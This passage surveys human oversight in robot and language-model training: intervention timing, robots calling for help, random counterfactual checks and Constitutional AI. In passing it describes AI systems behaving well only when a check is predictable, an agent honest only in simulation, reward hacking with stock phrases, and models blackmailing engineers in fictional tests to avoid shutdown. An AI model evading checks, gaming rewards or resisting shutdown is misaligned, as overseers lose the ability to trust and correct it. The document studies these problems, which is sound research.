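RLIF's simulated supervisor reacts to the action the agent has just chosen, but real people seem to react to how the robot is doing over a longer time. In the *Q-OIL* study, eight people supervised simulated robots that were learning with HIL-SERL, and they tended to step in when progress stalled. All eight had experience operating robots remotely. Over 24 runs totaling about 200,000 steps, they controlled the robots for roughly 40,000.

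The researchers trained a separate value function for each task and used it to score the robots' and people's actions. The robot's current action scored about the same whether or not the person took over, but the estimated value had levelled off or fallen in the steps before a takeover. A rule based on stalled progress over the previous nine steps identified 61% of the takeovers in held-out data, compared with 45% for a rule based on the robot's current action. However, only 17.5% of the takeovers predicted by the better rule actually happened, so much of people's timing remains unexplained.

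If people take over in response to a stall, the step just before the takeover may not be the one that caused the stall. RLIF's algorithm then has to determine which earlier steps to penalize.

The same data cast doubt on RECAP's assumption that corrections are good. The person's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal. The researchers also estimated how long the task would take after each action, relative to the best action available, which scores 1. Actions during takeovers scored 3.16 on average, compared with 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations by people. Perhaps people control the robot worse in a takeover because they start from an awkward position and have no time to plan.

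These scores may be somewhat unfair to the operators. Many tasks have more than one good solution. If a person grasps an object from the left when the trained policy would grasp it from the right, the value function could give the person's action a low score even though it would have worked. A robot that copies both solutions may also end up with a muddled mixture.

The choice of simulated supervisor can also change which algorithm looks best. When the supervisor reacted to single bad actions, HG-DAgger did relatively well and HIL-SERL did badly, but HIL-SERL did better when takeovers were random. The ranking of six algorithms matched the one from tests with four human operators only when the simulated supervisor reacted to stalls. Results from simulated takeovers, including most RLIF results, therefore need to be checked with human operators.

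### A takeover as a hint

*Q-OIL* concludes that a robot should treat a correction as something worth trying, not as the right answer. Its algorithm adds a small bonus to the reward for each step on which the person has control. A simple bonus would teach the robot to get into trouble in order to be rescued. With the bonus of 0.025 and discount factor of 0.99 used in the simulations, a 50-step takeover would be worth about 0.99 at its start, almost as much as finishing the task if success earns 1.

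To prevent this, the algorithm keeps two value functions, which learn towards different targets:

Task value: r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Optimistic value: r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy follows the optimistic value, so it tends to try what the operator did. But both formulas use the task value, which contains no bonus, for everything that happens afterwards. A mistake that leads to a takeover therefore gains no value from the bonuses that follow. When the researchers used one value function for both purposes, larger bonuses made the robot perform worse. The bonus also has less effect as the robot improves, because takeovers make up a smaller share of the stored steps.

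In one test, a two-armed robot had to pick up a bottle and put it into the side pocket of a backpack. After training with Q-OIL, it succeeded in 50% of 30 attempts. With a method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections, it never succeeded. Q-OIL also required 17 takeovers during training, compared with 36 for the other method, and the operator controlled 18.1% of the steps rather than 25.2%. In a second test, pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, the success rates were 70% for Q-OIL and 30% for the other method, but with only ten attempts each. One person supervised the tests on a single arm, so other operators might get different results.

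### Copying only the reliable corrections

A robot could also learn when to trust its operator. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, trained robots to imitate people closely only where people act consistently. Their method, SiLRI, estimates the average human action in each state, μ(s), and how much human actions vary around it, σ(s). It then tries to keep the robot's action π(s) within a limit:

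‖π(s) − μ(s)‖ ≤ κσ(s)

where κ is a constant. For example, people pick up a decorative knot in much the same way each time, so the limit is tight and the robot imitates them. When they try to hang the knot on a small hook, their movements vary widely. The limit is then loose, and the robot relies more on its value function. Another network adjusts the weight of imitation in each state, increasing it when the robot exceeds the limit and reducing it otherwise.

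On the knot task, SiLRI succeeded every time after an hour of training, while HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% as the method trained on more clumsy corrections. In a separate test, two operators trained a robot to push a T-shaped block into place. Doing the task by hand, the skilled operator averaged 99 steps and the unskilled one 125. SiLRI reached about 74% success with little difference between the operators, while HG-DAgger averaged 63% and varied much more.

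SiLRI still depends on the operator steering towards the goal. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a takeover as a sign that the person prefers their own action to the one the robot proposed. Training moves the policy towards the human action and away from the rejected one, but less strongly in states where the robot's current action seems at least as good as the human's. Mo and colleagues then tested both methods with deliberately crude help, from an operator who moved the robot out of danger but no closer to finishing. In a sandbag-moving task, SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell only from 68% to 52%.

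Both groups also tested HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger, and neither came close to HIL-SERL's original record on most tasks. These are success rates without human help:

| Task | Tested by | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | Zhao and colleagues | 93% | 93% | 100% | – |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Zhao and colleagues | 27% | 53% | 67% | – |
| Hanging a knot | Zhao and colleagues | 0% | 53% | 100% | – |
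| Picking up a spoon | Zhao and colleagues | 47% | 87% | 87% | – |
| Pressing a bell | Mo and colleagues | 98% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | Mo and colleagues | 36% | 26% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | Mo and colleagues | 16% | 12% | 66% | 68% |

Each group's own method did best or tied for best. Zhao and colleagues trained every method for only 40 to 65 minutes on these tasks, less than most of the original HIL-SERL runs. They also let objects move by up to 30 centimetres in each direction, compared with less than 10 in earlier experiments, and did not restrict the arm's rotation. This gives reinforcement learning far more to explore, while imitation can follow the operator straight to the goal. HIL-SERL's perfect scores are therefore probably due partly to small workspaces and longer training.

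### Rules for the operator

Zhao and colleagues found that the timing of takeovers strongly affected how well training worked. An operator who corrected every small error made the robot dependent on help. They wrote a procedure for operators:

- Complete the task by hand in the first three to five episodes.
- After that, if the robot goes badly off course, leave it alone until time runs out.
- If it goes badly wrong twice in the same place, step in early at that place in the next episode.
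- After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

They admit that nobody can follow these rules strictly while driving a robot. The operator also has to watch for errors by the success classifier, which still makes many mistakes in live training even if it scored 95% beforehand. In their system, the operator corrects a wrong classification with a foot pedal, and the classifier retrains on the correction.

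Under these rules, an operator who does nothing may be deliberately letting the robot fail. An algorithm such as RLIF, which gives its highest reward to every step without a takeover, would train the robot as if that failure were acceptable. The operator's instructions and the learning algorithm therefore have to interpret the absence of a takeover in the same way.

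## Learners that decide when to call a human

If the robot decides when to call for help, the operator doesn't have to watch the whole run and can supervise several robots at once. But a robot that doesn't detect a problem gets no help, so learner-gated help depends on a good trigger, the rule that determines when the robot calls.

### Novel states and risky states

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) combined two triggers for calling a human. Their robot learns by imitation, without reward, though they hoped to extend the method to reinforcement learning.

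The novelty trigger calls the person when a state is unlike those in their demonstrations. The program trains several copies of the policy on different random samples of the person's actions. The copies' actions differ more in unfamiliar states, so the variance of those actions measures novelty.

Some familiar states are also dangerous, because a small error there ruins the attempt. A value function therefore estimates the discounted probability that the robot will finish the task, and risk is 1 minus this estimate. The robot calls a human if either novelty or risk exceeds its own threshold.

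The person sets a budget, such as calls on 1% of steps, and the program puts each threshold at the level that 1% of earlier steps exceeded. The robot gets control back once its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median of earlier steps. This condition is stricter than the one for calling, so that control doesn't switch back and forth repeatedly.

Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as

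B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers in an episode, L is the time lost in switching, and I is the number of actions the person takes per takeover. In a simulated task, threading a ring over a cylinder, ThriftyDAgger called 0.88 times per successful episode, and the person took 43.6 actions. SafeDAgger, an earlier learner-gated method, called 3.89 times for 19.8 actions. The burdens are 43.6 + 0.88L and 19.8 + 3.89L, so ThriftyDAgger is easier on the person only if each switch costs more than about eight steps.

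It also trained a better robot, which later succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 24 for SafeDAgger and 57 for the human-gated HG-DAgger. Removing either trigger lowered that to 49 successes.

Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots for 350 steps, and played a memory card game whenever no robot needed help. With HG-DAgger they had no time for the game, because they had to watch all three robots. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. People spent a similar number of steps controlling the robots, about 179 with ThriftyDAgger and 198 with HG-DAgger. But with ThriftyDAgger they didn't have to watch the robots constantly, and they used that time to match 33 pairs of cards.

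### Irreversible states and stalled progress

PAINT, which Xie, Tajwar and colleagues described in *When to Ask for Help* (2022), calls a human when the robot reaches an irreversible state, meaning one it can't get out of by itself, for example after it has pushed an object off the table. It needs labelled examples to recognise these states. Every state after the first irreversible one in an episode is irreversible too, so a person can find the first with a binary search, which takes about ten labels for an episode of 1,000 steps. Because the call comes after the accident, this trigger is useful only where a person can undo the damage.

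People supervising robots often step in because progress has stalled, and a robot can ask for help for the same reason. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) tests such a rule, SPARQ, on a simulated arm that has to pick up a cube. The arm asks for help if its results get worse by more than a set amount or fail to improve for a set number of steps. It can't ask, even in an emergency, if it has used up its query budget or has just asked.

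After 50,000 steps, the arm succeeded every time and had used 13% of its budget, compared with 27% for an arm that always asked for help. An arm with no help succeeded 61% of the time. But an arm that asked at random moments did just as well as the first, also using 13% of the budget. The experiment shows that about half the help was enough, but not that the timing mattered. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which the arm sees only the cube's position and chooses where to move its hand.

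### A trigger that learns from the person

*Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, by Xue, An and Yan, gives a driving-simulator example in which a trigger that measured uncertainty was unlikely to call a human even though the car was pointing in a dangerous direction. A dangerous place can stop looking uncertain once the agent has been there a few times. A second trigger, which copied people's past decisions to intervene, tended to call at a safe step, probably because people had been overcautious near hazards.

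Their own system, AGSA, trains a separate gate to decide when to call. At each call, the person says whether it was warranted, drives for a few steps, and then says whether this takeover went better than the previous one. A reward model learns from these comparisons, and the gate's reward for a call is

I + λ · (predicted reward over the takeover)

where I is the person's verdict on the call and λ sets the weight of the second term. The gate calls whenever it estimates that calling has a higher long-term value than not calling. The driving agent gets −1 for the step before each call and 0 for its other steps, much as in RLIF. It doesn't train on the person's actions, which may be clumsy.

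Xue and colleagues tested AGSA with students who were new to the simulator, and added random control delays. The students were involved in 39.5% of the 20,000 training steps, while RLIF required their attention on every step. In tests without human help, the car trained with AGSA succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 19% for the one trained with RLIF. The penalty for collisions and leaving the road during training was also lower with AGSA, at 51 compared with 63, so having novices watch constantly did not make training safer.

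The students judged only the calls that the gate made. If the gate fails to call a human while the car heads for a wall, nobody labels the missed call as a mistake, and the gate can learn from it only if the reward model gives the situation a low score.

### UniIntervene: a rescue before the human steps in

Even a well-timed call takes up a person's time, so *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a recovery policy to HIL-SERL that has the robot try to fix the problem itself before it calls a human.

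The trigger depends on a value function trained beforehand on recorded successes and failures. In a successful episode, the target value rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. In a failed one, it stays at 0. The resulting value V is a rough estimate of how much of the task the robot has completed. A low V doesn't justify a rescue, since every episode starts low and V can dip while the robot adjusts its grip. Deng and colleagues therefore use the recent trend:

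R = (1 − V) · Σ 0.9^i · (0.005 − ΔVᵢ), for i = 0 to 7

ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago, and 0.005 is the least progress expected per step. The factor 0.9^i gives older steps less weight. A logistic function turns R into a score between 0 and 1, and the rescue starts at 0.5, which corresponds to R = 0. For example, if V is now 0.3:

| Value over the last eight steps | R | Rescue? |
|---|---|---|
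| Rises by 0.02 on every step | −0.06 | No |
| Rises by 0.02 on seven steps, then drops by 0.05 | −0.01 | No |
| Stays the same | 0.02 | Yes |

Deng and colleagues included the factor 1 − V to reduce the risk score near the end of a task. The factor can't prevent a rescue at this threshold, because multiplying R by a positive number doesn't change its sign. In practice, a neural network estimates the score, so the trigger follows the formula only approximately.

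The recovery policy gets its target states from a memory of 120 to 240 entries per task. Each entry pairs a state from an earlier episode with a later state in the same episode that had a much higher value. The program finds the entry most similar to the robot's current situation, and the recovery policy produces eight actions that move the robot towards that entry's higher-value state. The policy learned to do this by imitating the recorded stretches between such pairs. The paper's main text describes the memory as a record of past interventions, which would mean that the robot's recoveries build on earlier human takeovers. The appendix, however, describes a search through earlier runs for any stretch where the value rose sharply, whether or not a person was in control.

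Deng and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with and without UniIntervene on a real robot arm:

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, with UniIntervene | Intervention rate, HIL-SERL | Intervention rate, with UniIntervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up an eggplant | 90% | 95% | 28.7% | 10.0% |
| Inserting a tube | 60% | 70% | 30.2% | 15.8% |
| Inserting a memory card | 85% | 95% | 32.3% | 12.1% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 85% | 90% | 30.5% | 10.9% |
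| Folding a towel | 85% | 90% | 49.8% | 24.1% |
| Average | 81% | 88% | 34.3% | 14.6% |

The intervention rate fell by at least 47% on every task. The gain in success is less certain, because each figure comes from 20 attempts. In total, the robot succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts rather than 81, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A mistaken value function would undermine the whole system. It selected the states in the memory, and its estimates are the trigger's input. The trigger also learned from examples produced by applying fixed rules to those estimates. On two of the tasks, it scored 0.88 out of 1 for agreement with those examples, but this score doesn't measure how often it detects real trouble. If the value rises while the robot is heading for a failure, the trigger gets no signal to fire.

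### Whether someone still has to stand by

UniIntervene never calls the operator, who still decides when to take over in unsafe or unfamiliar situations. The lower intervention rate means the operator spends less time in control but still has to watch just as much.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to automate all the interventions with fixed rules and a single recorded demonstration. Their system, AutoSERL, works as follows:

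- If the robot's hand strays more than 2 centimetres from the demonstrated path, the program moves it to a nearby point further along.
- If the hand makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, the program moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
- Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, the program stops intervening.

The robot needed 8 to 45 minutes of training on each of six tasks to succeed in 50 out of 50 attempts. AutoSERL was faster than HIL-SERL on three tasks, equally fast on two and slower on one. But every episode in this comparison started from the same position. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one demonstration can't show the robot how to recover when a task can go wrong in many ways. They also write that the training used manually annotated rewards, which suggests a person still had to judge whether the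 robot had succeeded.

*UniIntervene++*, from October 2026, chooses between the learned policy and two kinds of automatic help. One steers the hand back towards a demonstration. The other is a program that locates the objects and carries out a plan for the task, such as reopening the gripper and trying the grasp again. A scheduler learns during training which of the three to use, and receives a small penalty each time it chooses help. It also runs the policy alone at regular intervals, because the policy's improvement could go undetected if it always had help.

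The researchers tested all four systems on five tasks, three of which also appeared in the UniIntervene experiments:

| System | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 84% | 54% |
| AutoSERL | 74% | 14% |
| UniIntervene | 84% | 19% |
| UniIntervene++ | 90% | 0.8% |

Human control almost disappeared, but some form of help still controlled the robot on 56% of training steps. The task program mattered most. The researchers tried removing it on two tasks, and the robot learned neither. Some of the operator's work has therefore moved to whoever prepares a program for each task.

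The comparison also depends on how readily the operator takes over. In the whiteboard-wiping task with HIL-SERL, a person controlled 31% of steps in the first paper and 63% in the second, even though some of the same researchers worked on both.

In the longest run, the UniIntervene++ operator controlled the robot for about 24 seconds out of 131 minutes, or 0.3% of the time. The takeovers came mostly early in training, when the policy could still move the robot into unsafe states. The researchers kept the human override as a safety measure throughout, so someone had to stand by. None of the three papers reports how much time this took.

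### When asking for help is enough

Experiments cannot guarantee that a robot will call for help in time, but *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives conditions under which a guarantee is possible. In its model, an agent faces T situations in sequence, and in each it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm.

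Let μₜ be the probability that the action at step t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The probability of getting through the whole run is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Most learning theory uses the sum of the payoffs instead, which can hide the danger. An agent that is 99.9% safe on each of 1,000 steps has a high average payoff, but only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe on every step.

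The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's own. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as runs get longer. They prove that in general no algorithm can achieve both. If the agent's questions become rare, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

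The proof divides situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't use the safe action in one section to work out the safe action in another. Suppose there are 100,000 sections, a million steps and 10,000 questions. The questions cover at most a tenth of the sections, so the agent has to guess on about 90% of steps and chooses the wrong action on about 45% of all steps. If each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 400,000, the chance of a catastrophe is about 68%. With a million sections, 100 million steps and 100,000 questions, the risk per mistake falls to 1 in 4 million, but the agent makes so many more mistakes that its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000.

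A guarantee becomes possible if what the mentor teaches in one situation applies to others. The algorithm keeps a weighted set of rules that the mentor might be following and limits its number of mistakes by reducing the weight of rules that disagree with the mentor's answers. Before taking the action a rule recommends, it checks how far the current situation is from the nearest one in which the mentor chose that action, and asks for help if the distance is too large. This check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The algorithm also asks at random now and then, even in familiar situations.

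If n numbers describe each situation, the limits on regret and on the share of steps with a question shrink roughly as

regret: T^(−1/(2n + 1))

questions: T^(−1/(4n + 2))

This result depends on several assumptions. One way to test them is to imagine a program that looks at spots on X-rays and decides whether to order a biopsy, with a doctor as its mentor.

**Similar cases need similar treatment.** Using the mentor's action from a case at distance D must not change the probability of avoiding catastrophe by more than L × D, where L is a constant. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, using the doctor's decision on a 3 mm spot for a 3.1 mm spot adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, size in millimetres is the wrong measure of similarity, and the program needs a measure that puts these two spots far apart.

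**The mentor's rule must be learnable.** The program needs a set of possible rules that includes the doctor's, and this set can't be too flexible. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of cases that the rules can sort into "biopsy" and "no biopsy" in every possible way. For rules that order a biopsy above some cut-off size, this number is 1. If the right answer could change independently with every hundredth of a millimetre, the program would again face the situation in the negative proof.

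**The cases must be spread out enough.** Otherwise, even with a simple cut-off, an opponent could keep choosing spots between the largest the doctor had passed and the smallest the doctor had sent for biopsy. Patients don't arrive in this way, so a hospital might meet the condition, but a deterministic game could hardly do so because each action leads to exactly one next state. The proof doesn't need this condition if the set of rules passes a stricter test of learnability (finite Littlestone dimension), but cut-off rules on a continuous scale fail that test.

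**The mentor must be safe, consistent and available.** The agent learns to be only nearly as safe as the mentor. If the mentor is a doctor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe per case, the doctor would almost certainly cause one within a million cases, so an agent that matched the doctor would not be safe over that many cases. The mentor must also answer whenever the agent asks, before the agent acts, and always follow the same rule.

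### When the agent lives with its mistakes

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result on avoiding catastrophe to agents that also seek reward, as a robot with a job to do must. Their actions can have permanent effects, and nobody resets the agents.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). An agent with no help cannot tell which is which, and it cannot undo its choice. Some earlier definitions of regret compare the agent with a better policy only in the states the agent has reached. An agent in Hell then counts as successful, since no action there is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues instead compare separate runs by the agent and the mentor from the same starting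 point. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, with rewards of 1 and 0, the agent's regret grows by 1 on every step after the first.

They prove that, with the same kind of algorithm, the agent's average reward per step approaches or exceeds the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks a question approaches zero. The agent never sees the reward and learns only from the mentor's answers. The proof splits the loss into two parts, one from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same state and one from ending up in worse states than the mentor would have reached. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe under every danger that fits the assumptions keeps both losses small, because being led into a worse state can itself count as a catastrophe. The proof also assumes that, in any state, the action the mentor would choose in a similar state leads to nearly the same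 outcomes as the action the mentor would choose in that state.

Two earlier papers had proved comparable results for worlds with a finite number of states, where an agent could eventually ask about every state. The new result allows infinitely many states, but learning can be extremely slow. The upper limit on the fraction of steps where the agent asks a question shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe each state. This is faster than in the 2024 paper. Halving the limit requires a run 16 times as long when n is 1 and about 4 million times as long when n is 10, and a camera image contains thousands of numbers. Plaut and colleagues expect that examples collected beforehand would help, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space of states with questions.

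They do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It is slow, and it has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation. The uncertainty trigger in the driving simulator failed at a similar task, and detecting unfamiliar situations reliably remains a major open problem.

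## Human labels on a sample: random checks and targeted corrections in language model training

A robot that decides when to call for help gets no help with problems it doesn't detect. If a program instead picks decisions at random for a person to check, any mistake may come up for review, including one the system didn't detect. Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 preference experiment, proposed supervising very capable systems this way in *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post on the website Arbital.

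A program randomly selects a small fraction of decisions for human review, 0.001% in Christiano's example. For each selected decision, a person studies the context and gives a judgment, perhaps long after the system has acted. Whether or not a decision is selected, the system predicts what the person would say if it were and acts on that prediction. The real judgments are used to train and test the predictor. Christiano calls the human "counterfactual" because nearly every decision depends on a judgment that a person would have given but never did.

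This way, one person can oversee many machines and can spend hours on a decision that took a machine a second. A group could also judge the decisions, since nobody is waiting for the answer. Christiano compares this with giving the system a fixed rule, such as buying whatever will probably be worth more tomorrow. A trading program with that rule might buy an asset that is about to be frozen, or make a purchase that causes legal trouble. A person would object to such purchases without having listed them in advance, and a good predictor would predict the objection.

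The scheme depends on how accurate the predictor is. If it is very accurate, any failure is either a rare misprediction or a mistake the person would have made too. A weak predictor will let through actions that a person would have stopped. Christiano suggests recording the context of some decisions and having people deliberate on them at length. If the machine predicts their conclusions better than a person's quick decision does, there is much less reason to have a live human supervisor.

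The coin must also be unpredictable, because a system that could predict it might behave well only when someone was going to check, like the agent in Langlois and Everitt's experiment that was honest only in the simulation. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, another Arbital post, Christiano describes the scheme as ordinary machine learning on a random sample that keeps growing while the system is in use. A system that trains once on a fixed dataset can fail when conditions change, or when it has learned a coincidence that holds only in that dataset. But if any decision may become a training example, and the system can't tell which, the decisions people check can't differ noticeably from the rest.

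*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* adds that the prediction must not influence the person's judgment, or the system could learn to make predictions that come true because people believe them. This is hard to ensure if the person judges a decision after the system has acted on it. A comment under the post also points out that if several systems predict the same thing and each randomizes independently, hiding one system's prediction doesn't stop the others' predictions from influencing the outcome.

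### What ten checks a day can find

A system that makes a million decisions a day would get ten random checks a day at a rate of 0.001%. If each check takes ten minutes, the person works for 100 minutes. Suppose one decision in 100,000 is a failure of a particular kind. The failure happens ten times a day, and each occurrence has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a check, so the average wait until a person sees one is

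1 / (10 × 0.00001) = 10,000 days

or about 27 years, by which time it has happened about 100,000 times. More common failures come to light sooner:

| Share of decisions that fail | Failures per day | Average wait until a person checks one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 2.7 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 27 years |

People would have to check about 3,300 decisions a day to see the rarest of these failures once a month. At ten minutes per decision, this would take about 70 people working full time.

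A clean record is weak evidence for the same reason. If the failure rate is f, the chance that n random checks find no failures is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is about 5% when f is 3/n. After a year of ten checks a day with no failure found, the overseer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/3,650, or 0.08%, which still allows about 800 failures a day.

Christiano argues that a capable predictor doesn't need examples of every kind of failure. Someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can infer that the speaker would object to dropping them. Inferences like this reduce the number of judgments needed for training, but not the number needed to verify that rare failures are absent, because the chance of finding a failure depends only on the failure rate and the number of checks.

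Random checks work much better against a failure that has become common. For example, once the Road Runner agent had found the gap in its Blocker, its death rate climbed to nearly 0.005 per frame. At that rate, a person checking a random 0.1% of 10 million frames would have seen about 50 deaths. At the Pong overseer's pace of 0.8 seconds per frame, the checks would have taken 2.2 hours.

Checking even less often causes problems for the people doing the checking. Someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten what the job is. *Humans get different counterfactuals* warns that when a very unlikely event happens, people may conclude that all their models are wrong and act strangely. Christiano's solution is to have one person cover thousands of machines, so that the person is consulted routinely even though each machine rarely needs help.

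Checks after the fact also can't undo harm. *Low-stakes alignment* states when this is tolerable. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before it has trained on the latest data, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, to roughly

ρ × k × √T

The average loss per decision then shrinks as T grows. But this limit is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before it is retrained, is small compared with what is at stake. That may be true when the damage is a million clumsy chatbot replies, but may not be when it is one irreversible accident. With random checks, retraining can't fix a failure directly until somebody has seen an example, so for the failure that takes 27 years to find, k is effectively 10 billion.

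In *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), a project summary, Christiano identifies two unsolved problems. A wrong prediction of the human's judgment can cause harm, and some decisions are too complex for people to judge unaided. A system with the motive and ability to exclude people could also ignore this oversight, as it could any other kind.

### Written principles in place of harm labels

A language model can also predict a person's judgment from written instructions. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used such predictions to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm.

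The process started with a model that people had trained only to be helpful, and which would help a user hack a neighbour's wifi. Four times for each prompt, the model criticised its own answer using a written principle drawn at random, then rewrote the answer. A fresh model then learned to imitate the rewritten answers.

For the reinforcement learning stage, this model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, received both answers and a principle, such as one asking which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probability it assigned to each answer became the label, so μ₁ in the loss formula from the 2017 preference experiment might be 0.7 instead of 1. These graded labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were all close to 0% or 100%,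 so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the trained chatbot gave more extreme answers.

A reward model learned from these labels and from human comparisons for helpfulness, and reinforcement learning then proceeded as usual. People still supplied much of the material:

| Material | From people | From a model |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for rewriting, 16 for comparing | – |
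| Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Prompts for helpfulness | 135,296 | – |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | – |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | – | 182,831 |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | – | 965,442 |

If a comparison takes a person a minute, which is only a guess, the feedback model replaced about 3,000 hours of human judging, and people did about 2,250 hours themselves. People also wrote examples to show the models how to criticise, rewrite and compare answers, and made over 18,000 further comparisons to test the finished models.

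In those tests, the models trained with AI feedback were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human harm labels, and they almost never gave evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". However, the comparison was not quite fair, because the human-trained models were judged by a standard that their labels didn't reflect. The crowdworkers who supplied those labels were simply asked about harm, and they tended to reward evasive answers. For the final tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objection if both answers were equally harmless.

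When researchers change their minds about what a good answer is, they can edit a written principle and have the feedback model redo its labels, whereas people would have to repeat all their comparisons. When some answers seemed too accusatory, Bai and colleagues rewrote the principles to discourage this, and the answers seemed to improve.

AI labels still allowed reward hacking. With too much training, the chatbot became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues warn that if developers need less human feedback, they may deploy systems that people have not observed enough to notice unexpected failures. Their method had no random human checks on the AI's harm labels during training. Beforehand, they tested how well language models could pick the better of two answers on 438 researcher-written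 comparisons. They concluded that models larger than their 52-billion-parameter one would probably compete with reward models trained on human labels.

Anthropic has trained its Claude models with versions of this method since 2023. In January 2026 it replaced its list of standalone principles with a longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. According to its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to generate several kinds of training data: material that helps it learn about the constitution, conversations where the constitution might be relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings most closely resemble the 2022 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic doesn't state how many human judgments the process still uses, and it acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may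 not always match the document.

The other kinds of data aim to teach the principles themselves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up on tests in which AI models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about a well-behaved AI reduced this kind of misbehaviour to less than a third of its original level.

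### Sending people to the likely errors

People can also correct AI labels instead of leaving a whole category of judgments to a model. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried to find the labels most likely to be wrong, so that people would need to look only at those. The method, whose name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, works on pairs of answers in rounds:

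1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads a description of the task and labels the better answer in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels.
3. A program calculates the gap in each pair, which is the reward model's score for the answer labelled better minus its score for the other. It then sorts the pairs by gap.
4. People relabel 4% of the pairs, from the low end of the list.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the most reliable AI labels, and the process repeats from step 3.

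The method works because a reward model learns the patterns that most of its labels share. If a label contradicts those patterns, the model may give the answer labeled better a lower score than the other answer, even though it trained on that label. A large positive gap between the two scores suggests that the label is right, while a small or negative gap suggests that it is wrong or that the pair is hard to judge.

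The curve of sorted gaps drops steeply at both ends and is flatter in the middle. Xu and colleagues use its bends as rough boundaries. Suppose the reliable region starts at a gap of +2. Below −2, the reward model's scores contradict the label about as strongly as they support the reliable ones, so the program reverses the label automatically. People start labelling at −2 and move up the list.

The human labels would have little influence among so many AI labels, so each one appears four times in the next training set. The program also leaves out AI labels close to the doubtful region, with a wide margin in the early rounds and a narrower one later. With these two steps, in a test that started from the labels of a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, the reward model's accuracy on one dataset rose from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. Without them, the same amount of human labelling raised it to only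 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels.

Xu and colleagues used two public datasets, one of chatbot conversations (HH-RLHF) and one of summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). They ran the loop on a random quarter of each, then used the final reward model to label the rest. With human labels on 6% of all the conversation pairs, or about 9,700, the reward model was 89.6% accurate, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. With human labels on 7% of all the summary pairs, or about 6,500, it was 88.0% accurate, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4o.

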